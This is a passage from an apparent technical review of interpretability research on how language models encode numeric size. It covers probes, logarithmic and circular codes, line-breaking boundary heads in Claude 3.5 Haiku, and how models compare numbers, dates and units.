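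The high $R^2$ is less informative than it looks because the test set had equally many numbers of each length, so most of the variation in their logarithms comes from length. Predicting the average logarithm for each length would already give an $R^2$ of about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe's predictions look much like this, with numbers of the same length forming horizontal bands, but by layer 10 they follow the individual numbers closely. In a control, probes did worse at predicting a random number with the same number of digits as the original, which supports the view that the models encode more than length.

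In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained similar probes on Mistral 7B. On artificial questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, $R^2$ was above 0.998 and the median error was 2.3%. On scientific papers, $R^2$ fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Probes trained on one notation also did poorly on the other, with an $R^2$ of only 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation they were trained on.

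Even the smaller error is too large for close comparisons, since 90 and 91 differ by only 1.1%. When Yuchi and colleagues compared two numbers by their predicted sizes, accuracy was at chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. They suggest that the next layer's attention could learn to extract this rough size through its query and key projections, but they didn't look for an attention head that does this.

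### A compressed scale

Training a probe to predict logarithms doesn't reveal how the model spaces numbers, because training fits the probe's weights to that target. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) instead used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which vectors vary most without using the numbers' values. Each prompt contained a few repetitions such as "12=12" and ended with a new number and an equals sign. The paper analyzed the vector at that last equals sign, so the results describe a number the model is about to repeat.

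The numbers came in clusters around powers of ten. If a model spaces them logarithmically, the step from 100 to 1,000 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, and the ratio of successive steps is 1. On a linear scale it is 10. Below 1, the scale is even more compressed than a logarithm. The columns on order show the rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Order of numbers | Ratio of steps | Order of letter strings |
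|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |

All six ratios are far closer to 1 than to 10. The last column is a control that uses strings of random letters about as long as the numbers. Mistral and Pythia order these strings nearly as well as real numbers, so length may account for much of their result. In Llama 3.1, the main direction hardly orders the numbers. A supervised method given the values found a direction in that model with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the size information is present but doesn't dominate. The supervised method also stretched the scale towards the raw values it was fitted to predict. In Llama 2, for example, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 2.62.

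*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Weber's law says that the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to size, so an extra gram is easier to feel when added to ten grams than to a hundred. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the difference between two numbers' logarithms accounted for 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, while the plain difference accounted for 14 to 32%. The logarithm also fitted better than the plain difference in every layer tested in the second half of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, though its fit was weaker in Qwen. The numbers' length mattered here too, but less than their size. Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression would give similar results, so the scale need not be exactly logarithmic.

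Zhu and colleagues called the encoding linear, but their probes predicted logarithms. There was therefore little conflict between their work and Cacioli's, though Cacioli claims to resolve one.

Compression also appears over the shorter range from 1 to 100. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) examines how the language models inside several vision-language systems represent these numbers. In the systems that count objects best, a logarithmic curve fitted the main direction of variation with an average $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line. The weaker systems put the numbers in a much less consistent order. Even in the stronger systems, the main direction accounted for only about a third of the variation between numbers, so the models may also encode numbers in other ways.

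### What compression does to attention scores

Suppose a head's score is proportional to the logarithm of a number, $s = c \ln m$. The ratio of the attention weights on two numbers $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^c$$

The preference between two numbers depends only on their ratio. With $c = 1$, each number simply gets attention in proportion to its size.

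To compare this with a linear scale, choose $c \approx 10.5$, which makes 11 score exactly 1 higher than 10:

| Pair | Gap, linear scale | Gap, logarithmic scale | Larger number's share, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 90 and 91 | 1 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 500 and 501 | 1 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 7.27 | 99.9% |
| 90 and 100 | 10 | 1.11 | 75% |

On the linear scale, 91 gets 73% of the weight it shares with 90, just as 11 does with 10. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between 90 and 91 is almost nine times smaller than the gap between 10 and 11, and attention splits nearly evenly between 90 and 91. The larger number still scores higher, but its advantage is smaller when both numbers are large and close together.

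A head can restore the gap by raising $c$. For 91 to score 1 higher than 90, $c$ has to be about 90, and the scores from 1 to 100 then span about 417 points, compared with 99 on the linear scale. Raising $c$ also multiplies any noise in the size coordinate by the same factor, so it can't separate two numbers that the representation doesn't clearly distinguish.

### Digits and circles

Models also store numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied the errors of Llama 3 8B. When the model added seven numbers, its wrong answers were mostly off by a multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had gotten one digit wrong. When it had to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in a single digit, it was wrong in 6% of cases for the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model relied on one noisy size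 coordinate, it should have made by far the fewest errors on the hundreds.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit as a point on a circle, with digit $d$ at the angle $2\pi d/10$. On numbers up to 2,000 held out from training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and probes that read the whole value from a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has a separate token for every number up to 999, so its tokeniser doesn't force it to represent these numbers digit by digit.

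Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with several circles. For numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they approximate the vector for a number $a$ by

$$h(a) \approx a\,u + \sum_{T} \left[\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) c_T + \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) s_T\right], \quad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the line, and $c_T$ and $s_T$ are the two directions of the circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. A line with one circle makes a helix. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. In GPT-J, the line's main direction is nearly straight from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100, so a head that ranks two-digit numbers correctly might misplace three-digit ones.

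Period 10 also appears in successor heads, attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 12 into 13. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identifies ten features in Pythia-1.4B, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32", "172", "February" and "twelve". A probe trained to read the last digit of numerals also gave the correct digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words. Swapping one feature for another changes the head's output. For example, replacing the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the feature for 7 makes "eighth" the head's top answer.

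Successor heads increase a number in the copying step, through the value vector, so they aren't evidence that the query-key product uses the ten features. The heads also favour numbers above the right answer over numbers below it. The features don't produce this bias, so Gould and colleagues conclude that the heads must use other numeric information too.

### Several codes in one vector

A vector with thousands of coordinates has room for all of these codes. In the formula above, a component can get the number's size by reading only the direction $u$, and another can get its last digit by reading $c_{10}$ and $s_{10}$. If the directions are orthogonal, neither reading affects the other.

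If a head's key matrix mixes the linear and periodic parts of a number's representation, its scores rise and fall as the number grows. Suppose a head scores each number $a$ by $0.1a + \cos(2\pi a/10)$. It gives 10 a score of 2 and 15 a score of 0.5, although its scores rise with size over longer distances. It would usually score a number in the 90s above one in the 40s, but it would often rank two numbers with the same tens digit in the wrong order.

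A linear probe can fit well without any line being present. Take the ten digits on a circle and fit the best linear probe for their values. It reaches an $R^2$ of 0.63 with these readings:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

A head that used this direction as its size direction would score 7 above 9 and give 0 and 4 the same score. But a circle lets a query give any chosen digit the highest score, because every point on a circle is an extreme point, as on the parabola.

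Even if a probe fits new numbers perfectly, this doesn't prove that the model represents numbers along a line. For example, a model could have a separate coordinate for each possible tens digit and each possible units digit. A probe could then read 57 exactly by giving the coordinate for "five tens" a weight of 50 and the one for "seven units" a weight of 7. The model would store only the digits, and the probe would compute the size by adding the weights.

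This distinction matters less for an attention head than for a theory of how models store numbers. Keys, like linear probes, are linear functions of the residual stream, so a head could learn the same weights as a probe and rank 57 above 49. A good linear probe therefore shows that a size direction is available to a head at that layer, but not that any head has learned to use it.

A probe also has to fit numbers it wasn't trained on. Cacioli's probes reached a perfect $R^2$ at every layer, but a linear probe can fit almost any labels when it has only 26 numbers and 4,096 coordinates for each.

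### Which layers contain these codes

Most of this evidence comes from vectors that at least one layer has already processed:

| Source | Where in the model | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues | Output of the first MLP layer | Last digit |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | From the end of the first layer | Line and circles |
| Levy and Geva | From layer 3 | Separate digits |
| Zhu and colleagues | All layers, best in the middle | Logarithm |
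| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Layers 1 to 18, depending on the model | Compressed scale |
| Cacioli | Mainly the second half | Compressed scale |

Input embeddings seem to be less orderly. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula captures much less of what GPT-J uses for addition before the first layer than after it. But the embeddings do have some order. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Shah and colleagues in which closer numbers had more similar embeddings.

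Yuchi and colleagues could read the sizes of numbers accurately only after several layers, and for numbers in scientific notation only near the top of the model. An attention head can't use a size that the model computes in a later layer, so first-layer heads, which read the embeddings directly, have the least information about size.

### Changing a number inside the model

Interventions test which codes a model uses. Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the sum of 5678 and 1234 and replaced its internal vector at one digit with the vector from a run on 9999. When they replaced the vector at the 7, the model answered 6932, the sum of 5698 and 1234. Their probes could confirm that the new vector also contained the partial value 999, but only the single digit affected the answer. Replacing vectors at ordinary words between the numbers had almost no effect, although the numbers' values were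 readable there too.

In Llama 3 8B, Levy and Geva rotated the circular representation of one digit by half a turn, which should change 375 to 325, for example. The model produced the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Changing the representation along a linear direction for size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that the circular digit representations matter, but that the model may also encode numbers in other, redundant ways.

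Which code matters depends on the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for a number in GPT-J with various approximations and measured how far each one raised the score of the right answer:

| Task | Full vector | Line and circles | Circles only | Smooth polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| Divide by 5 and round down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
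| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

For addition, the circles account for nearly all of the effect, and a smooth curve without them recovers less than half of it. For division, which depends mostly on size, the smooth curve recovers as much of the effect as the line and circles together.

Models seem to compare numbers using directions that represent size. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for two-digit numbers lie on a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues could change which of two numbers the model called larger by changing the vectors along a single direction at layer 13. MLP layers then carry out the comparison. In Llama 3 8B, Cacioli shifted vectors along a size direction while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, the shift changed the answer's probability by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as shifts in random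 directions. At layer 23, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one even though the logarithmic spacing was clearest there, so the layer with the clearest spacing is not necessarily the one where the model uses it.

### Birth years and populations

Models also represent quantities associated with words that aren't numbers, such as the birth year of a named person. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as when Karl Popper was born, and examined its internal vectors at the end of the name, about a third of the way through the model. Seven directions in these vectors together predicted the model's answers with an $R^2$ of 0.91 for birth year, but only 0.43 for elevation.

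They then shifted the vectors along one direction at a time. As the shift grew, the model's answer for Popper's birth year changed from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and then 1968. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated year was 0.84. The answers stayed the same over long stretches and then jumped. For the German town of Zittau, the model's answer went from 40,000 inhabitants to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, probably because these are common figures for the populations of China and the world.

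The edits also affected other properties. Shifting the birth-year direction changed the year of death the model stated, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later, but the side effects were widespread. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, edits affected other properties almost as strongly as the intended one (0.53 against 0.65 on average). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the properties may share a general direction from small to large, which the model converts into years or inhabitants depending on context.

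If so, a head could in principle pick the youngest person in a text that contains no dates, because the keys at the names would carry birth years. The experiments show that these directions influence answers, but not that they do so through attention scores.

### The size direction changes with the task

A head applies the same query-key matrix to every text, so it can only rely on a size direction that stays the same across texts. Hu and colleagues compared vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 in different kinds of sentence, such as "A number bigger than two is three" and "I have a total of 3 apples", three quarters of the way through several models. In a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training, the main directions for one kind of sentence usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. Linear maps could still align most pairs of sentence types well, with correlations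 typically between 0.8 and 0.9, which shows that the numbers kept a similar arrangement along different directions.

A head tuned to size in comparisons might therefore respond only weakly to size in sums. Nine numbers are a small sample, and alignments between high-dimensional vectors are easier to find with few points to match. In the same study, the direction that separates odd from even numbers was nearly at right angles to the size direction (88.8 degrees), so a head could rank numbers by size without favouring odd ones.

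Language models seem to represent the size of numbers in a less orderly way in ordinary text than in test sentences. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took numbers from web pages and probed for their order of magnitude, such as tens, hundreds or thousands. The best probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.54 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.69 in Qwen3-4B. The averages for each order of magnitude were spread over four or five dimensions, with no clear progression along the main ones. They also examined the 20 learned features that varied most with magnitude, at several layers of the Gemma models, and found none that rose or fell steadily with it.

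Bassi and Tomar then projected these averages through each head's query matrix. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that rearranged the averages most did not put them in numerical order along their main direction (the rank correlation was at most 0.23). The same test on indentation in Python code gave at least 0.77, so the method can detect order where it exists. But a head that picks the largest number needs ordered keys, not ordered queries, and they measured only the queries.

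## Comparing two counts inside the query-key product: line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest case of a pretrained model comparing two quantities through its query-key weights involves line lengths rather than written numbers. Many training texts, such as emails, scanned articles and source code, start a new line before the current one exceeds a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model needs to know the lengths of the current line and the earlier ones. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

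One prompt has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model has to infer all this from tokens that don't come with their lengths in characters.

Gurnee and colleagues also rewrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

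### A count that lies on a curve

After Haiku's first two layers, a linear probe can predict the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this $R^2$ would still mean a typical error of about 5 characters. A second probe, which treats each count as a separate category, also had a typical error of 5.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, even though a linear fit to the counts is good, as it was for the digits on a circle. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the averages. Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. At the word "called" in the example, two features are active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and one for about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count grows, so the model represents long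 lines less precisely.

Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have opposed ones, and counts further apart still have slightly similar ones again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. With 150 dimensions, each count's vector could resemble only those of its neighbours. Fitting that pattern into six dimensions produces ripples, much as a sharp peak built from only a few waves has smaller peaks beside it.

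Attention heads build most of this curve, and their outputs affect the count about four times as much as those of the MLP layers. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, using the number of tokens since the last line break and the lengths of those tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

To check whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace in an early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, they also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

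### Why one dimension would not do

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is that a query-key product of two single numbers only multiplies them, so, as the slope formula implies, it has no peak at a chosen difference. The second is that a straight line gives poor resolution. If the counts were evenly spaced on a ray, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, but normalisation would remove most of that difference in length. A straight line also covers at most half a turn in angle, which leaves neighbouring counts at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve can keep all its vectors at a similar length and still separate them.

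The first reason is weaker than it looks. Haiku stores line widths only at line-break tokens, so a head could mark those tokens with an extra coordinate and compare the count with the width by a threshold, as with a reference key. This would need only one dimension on each side to represent size. The head would attend increasingly to the line break as the line filled up. The need for resolution is therefore the better explanation for the curve.

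### The boundary head, step by step

The comparison takes place in what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads:

1. At the current token, the query carries the number of characters so far, $i$.
2. At an earlier line break, the key carries the width of the line that ended there, $k$.
3. The query and key matrices rotate the two curves relative to each other, so that count $i$ lines up with a width slightly larger than $i$.
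4. The score of the line break peaks when the current line is a few characters short of the earlier one, and the head attends to it.

A simplified version uses circles. Put each count on a circle that repeats every $T$ characters, do the same for widths, and rotate one circle by the angle for $\varepsilon$ characters. The dot product is then a wave that peaks where $k - i = \varepsilon$. Several circles together give

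$$s(i,k) = \sum_T \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(k-i-\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

Rotary encoding produces the same kind of sum from distances measured in tokens. In line breaking, the two angles are in the residual stream and represent character counts, and the head's learned weights set the offset $\varepsilon$.

The table compares this score with a plain product of sizes. It uses an invented head with an offset of 5 and three circles, which repeat every 160, 80 and 40 characters and take up six dimensions in total.

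| Line width | Characters so far | Remaining | Product of sizes | Rotated circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | −0.53 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 4,500 | −1.09 |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 7,000 | −0.53 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 9,500 | 3.00 |

The query-key product is second-highest for a line with 30 characters left. The rotated score depends only on the number of characters remaining, so one head can work for every line width.

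This requires a linear map that slides the curve along itself, moving every count forward by the same amount. Most strongly curved shapes have no such map, but curves built from circles do. Haiku's curve is close to one built from circles, since circular components explain at most 10% less of its variation than the best possible set of the same number of components.

Gurnee and colleagues checked the alignment by training one probe for each count and one for each width, then passing the probes' vectors through the weights of different heads:

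| Where they compared the vectors | Highest cosine similarity | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | About 0.25 | Width equal to the count |
| After a boundary head's query and key weights | About 1 | Width slightly above the count |
| After a random head's weights, same layer | Almost no structure | |

The rotation is therefore specific to the boundary head, and it strengthens a weak resemblance already present in the residual stream. Cosine similarity ignores vector lengths, so these figures show which pairs the head aligns most closely but not how large its scores are. The ringing also remains after the rotation, but Gurnee and colleagues say that softmax keeps these smaller peaks from disturbing the model.

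### Several heads measure the distance

A single peak can't tell the model how many characters remain. One boundary head in Haiku gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17, because these distances lie on opposite sides of its peak. Haiku uses several boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset:

| Head | Where its output changes most (characters remaining) |
|---|---|
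| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

When a head mainly shifts its attention between line breaks and other tokens, its output moves along a nearly straight line. The outputs of three heads, each moving along a different line, add up to a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced. Those two dimensions capture 92% of the variation. Similar sets of about three heads appear in several layers.

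Removing this two-dimensional subspace also raised the loss mainly at line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for the true number of remaining characters in the aluminum prompt with vectors for other numbers, the model's prediction of a line break changed. These experiments intervene on the boundary heads' inputs and outputs. The evidence for the rotation itself comes from the weights and from where each head's attention peaks, which is at the head's own distance from the end of the line, as expected from the weights.

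Gurnee and colleagues also tested the account by drawing the heads' attention away from the previous line break. In files that list changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place where the text starts afresh, and some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths, the heads attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction most came mainly from code. Strings that drew more attention away also tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

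Heads in this circuit can also have unrelated functions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that one of the heads that measure line width also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and links the pieces of long words.

### From a peak to an inequality

A boundary head scores widths $k$ close to $i + \varepsilon$ highest, rather than computing whether $i$ is less than $k$. This is the same relation as the parabola's peak, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a text contains lines of 40 and 80 characters, the current line has 42, and the offset is 5. The target is 47, so the head would attend more to the line break after the 40-character line, although the current line is already longer. In text with a fixed width this hardly matters, because all full lines have nearly the same length. Gurnee and colleagues did not study texts with varying widths, or how Haiku combines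 the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

The inequality comes later and concerns a different pair of quantities, the characters remaining and the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, these two vary along nearly perpendicular directions at the same position. If $r$ is the number of characters remaining and $\ell$ is the length of the next word, the relevant part of the vector is roughly

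$$r\,u + \ell\,v$$

with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular and of equal length. Reading along $u - v$ gives a number proportional to $r - \ell$, and the model should break the line when this is negative. Gurnee and colleagues tested a flat boundary of this kind on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, which means that it ranked a true line break above another token 91% of the time.

Some late features are active only when the expected next word is too long to fit, and they raise the probability of a line break. Others are active when the word just fits and lower that probability. So the query-key product estimates a difference, and a later step applies the threshold at a single position. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, Hindupur and colleagues found that attention only brings two written numbers together, and MLP neurons compare them.

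### The same geometry in Llama

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a very similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, one becomes active around the middle, and one peaks at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and is largest just before the target.

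The same heads work when the model has to infer the length. One experiment used a prompt with two random strings of equal length and the beginning of a third. The model stores the length of each finished string at the mark that closes it. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at these marks with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length.

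Target lengths form a curve in the heads' actual keys, and current positions form a similar curve in their queries. For two of the heads, the query and key are most similar when position and length are about equal. The third head is shifted, so early positions match longer lengths. All three heads share the same keys, so the shift has to come from the queries. The similarities between queries and keys also show ringing.

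This is the strongest replication of the query-key part, although two of its three authors also worked on the Haiku study. The experiments with swapped vectors show where the model stores the length. Dunefsky and colleagues observed the alignment of queries and keys but did not test it by changing it.

### The count curve in smaller models

More studies have looked for the count curve than for the boundary heads. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on text wrapped at 150 characters:

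| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |

The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% right, far less than the smaller Pythia-410M, so training data probably matters more than size. The two Pythia models have nearly equal probe scores but very different accuracy, so storing the count is evidently not enough to predict line breaks. The smaller model may be worse at comparing the count with the line width, but T-Tech did not examine that comparison.

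In most of these models, three dimensions capture at least 94% of the variation between counts, while Haiku needs more. In the stronger models, the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character line length. The period may therefore reflect the range of counts that T-Tech measured rather than a fixed cycle inside the models.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a single fixed width. The curve formed during a sudden change in training, around when the model began to predict breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

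Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether a cleaner curve improves line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B. The curve is a helix in three dimensions, and removing those dimensions sharply increased the model's errors. They then trained the model in two ways, once on the line breaks themselves and once only to bring its internal vectors closer to an ideal helix:

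| Model | Fit to an ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

The model with the best helix was not the most accurate. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the helix, possibly including changes to how later layers compare the count with the line width.

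## Whether pretrained attention heads choose tokens by numeric size

Haiku's boundary heads compare character counts, which the model works out for itself. For written numbers, the case that pretrained heads compare sizes is mostly an inference. To conclude that a head ranks numbers by size, one needs four premises:

1. The activations contain size along a linear direction.
2. Size is already there at the layer and token where the head forms its keys.
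3. The model uses this direction when it answers.
4. The head's query-key matrix reads the direction, so that attention scores rise or fall with size.

An attention head may select a number by its position in the sentence while an MLP layer compares the sizes, even if probes can decode a number's size from the model's activations and interventions show that the model uses it.

### GPT-2's greater-than circuit

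*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), an early study of comparison in a pretrained model, found this kind of division of labour. The study gave the smallest GPT-2 model sentences to complete, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 32. On average, the model put 82 percentage points more probability on valid years than on years too early.

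To find the parts responsible, they changed the start year to 1701 and passed the altered signal along one route at a time. If a component matters, feeding it the 01 makes the model accept years that are too early. Seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers mattered most. They preserved about 90% of the effect when everything else in the model received the altered input.

The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the 32, and their output raises the score of "32" itself as the next token. MLP layers turn this into a preference for larger numbers. Two of these layers raise the scores of the years above 32, and the last one raises roughly the first 50 of those. No single neuron does this, but in the layer that Hanna and colleagues examined most closely, the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the cutoff.

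Each sentence contains only one start year, so these heads could not select among start years by size. In one variation, the model had to continue an ascending list of years, such as 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679 and 1732. It used much the same circuit, plus two more heads and one more MLP layer. The relevant year in such a list is both the largest and the last, so a head could find it by either size or position.

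In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split GPT-2's query-key matrices into singular directions and learn which ones the model needs for particular tasks, including this one. The same method could reveal a size direction in the keys, as it did in the max-of-K models. But a sentence in this task has only one start year, so the heads don't need a size direction.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the geometry of the numbers matters. The years lay in order along a curve in the outputs of the relevant heads. Removing the dimensions that contain this curve hardly changed the model's behaviour. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the 82-point lead only to 65 points. They acknowledged that they had struggled to show experimentally that the ordered structure has any causal effect.

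### Directions that change the answer

Later interventions had more success. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B whether one person was born before another, for example Cristiano before Messi. They used only people whose birth years the model could state correctly. With the best wording, it answered about 75% correctly. Five directions in the vectors at the names predicted the birth years with an $R^2$ above 0.8.

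They then shifted the vector at the second name along the strongest of these directions. This flipped more yes-or-no answers than random shifts did, for both birth and death years. For the latitudes of places, where the model was right only 56% of the time, the advantage over random shifts was small. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results for birth years.

The measure counts every changed answer, whether it changed from "no" to "yes" or from "yes" to "no". If the model uses the direction as a date, making Messi younger should only change answers from "no" to "yes". Checking this would have made the evidence stronger.

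The shifts had an effect only in about the first half of the layers. After that point, the model has presumably moved the information it needs away from the name, which could be a birth year for a later layer to compare or the result of a comparison already made. El-Shangiti and colleagues didn't trace which heads or MLP layers read the direction, so their result supports the premise that the model uses size but doesn't show that a query-key matrix reads it.

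### Sizes that models store but use badly

Models can also contain the sizes of two numbers and still fail to compare them. Yuchi and colleagues asked which is larger when one number is in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. They compared the models' own answers with those of a linear classifier that reads the vector at the end of the question:

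| Model | Model's answers correct | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

Guessing between the two numbers would be right 50% of the time. When the numbers were in different notations, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly always chose the second, regardless of size. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

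The gap is slightly hard to interpret because the models answered after one solved example, while the classifier worked on prompts without one. A classifier can also do part of the comparison itself. If the vector contains the logarithms of both sizes, the difference between those logarithms is a linear function of the vector.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it to 95%. The models mostly represented the numbers' sizes before fine-tuning, so they may have lacked a way to use them.

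Units of measurement cause a related problem. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m even though its numeral is larger. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on such pairs. The models were accurate when one quantity was much larger than the other, but much less accurate when the two were close.

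They then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer over the other. For metric lengths, the table gives the $R^2$ of several sets of cues. Close pairs differ by a factor of at most about 1.6.

| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two lengths | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

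The true ratio varies little among close pairs, so it was bound to predict less for them. But two crude cues account for three quarters of the variation, which wouldn't happen if the model converted both lengths accurately before comparing them.

Interventions gave similar results. Sasaki and colleagues could steer answers best by intervening on the parts of the vectors aligned with the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. Intervening on the parts aligned with the two converted lengths worked less well, though better than chance. Sasaki and colleagues did not identify the heads or neurons involved.

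A query-key product could do the conversion in principle. The logarithm of a length is the logarithm of its numeral $r$ plus the logarithm of its unit's size $u$. If a key contains both, the head only has to add them:

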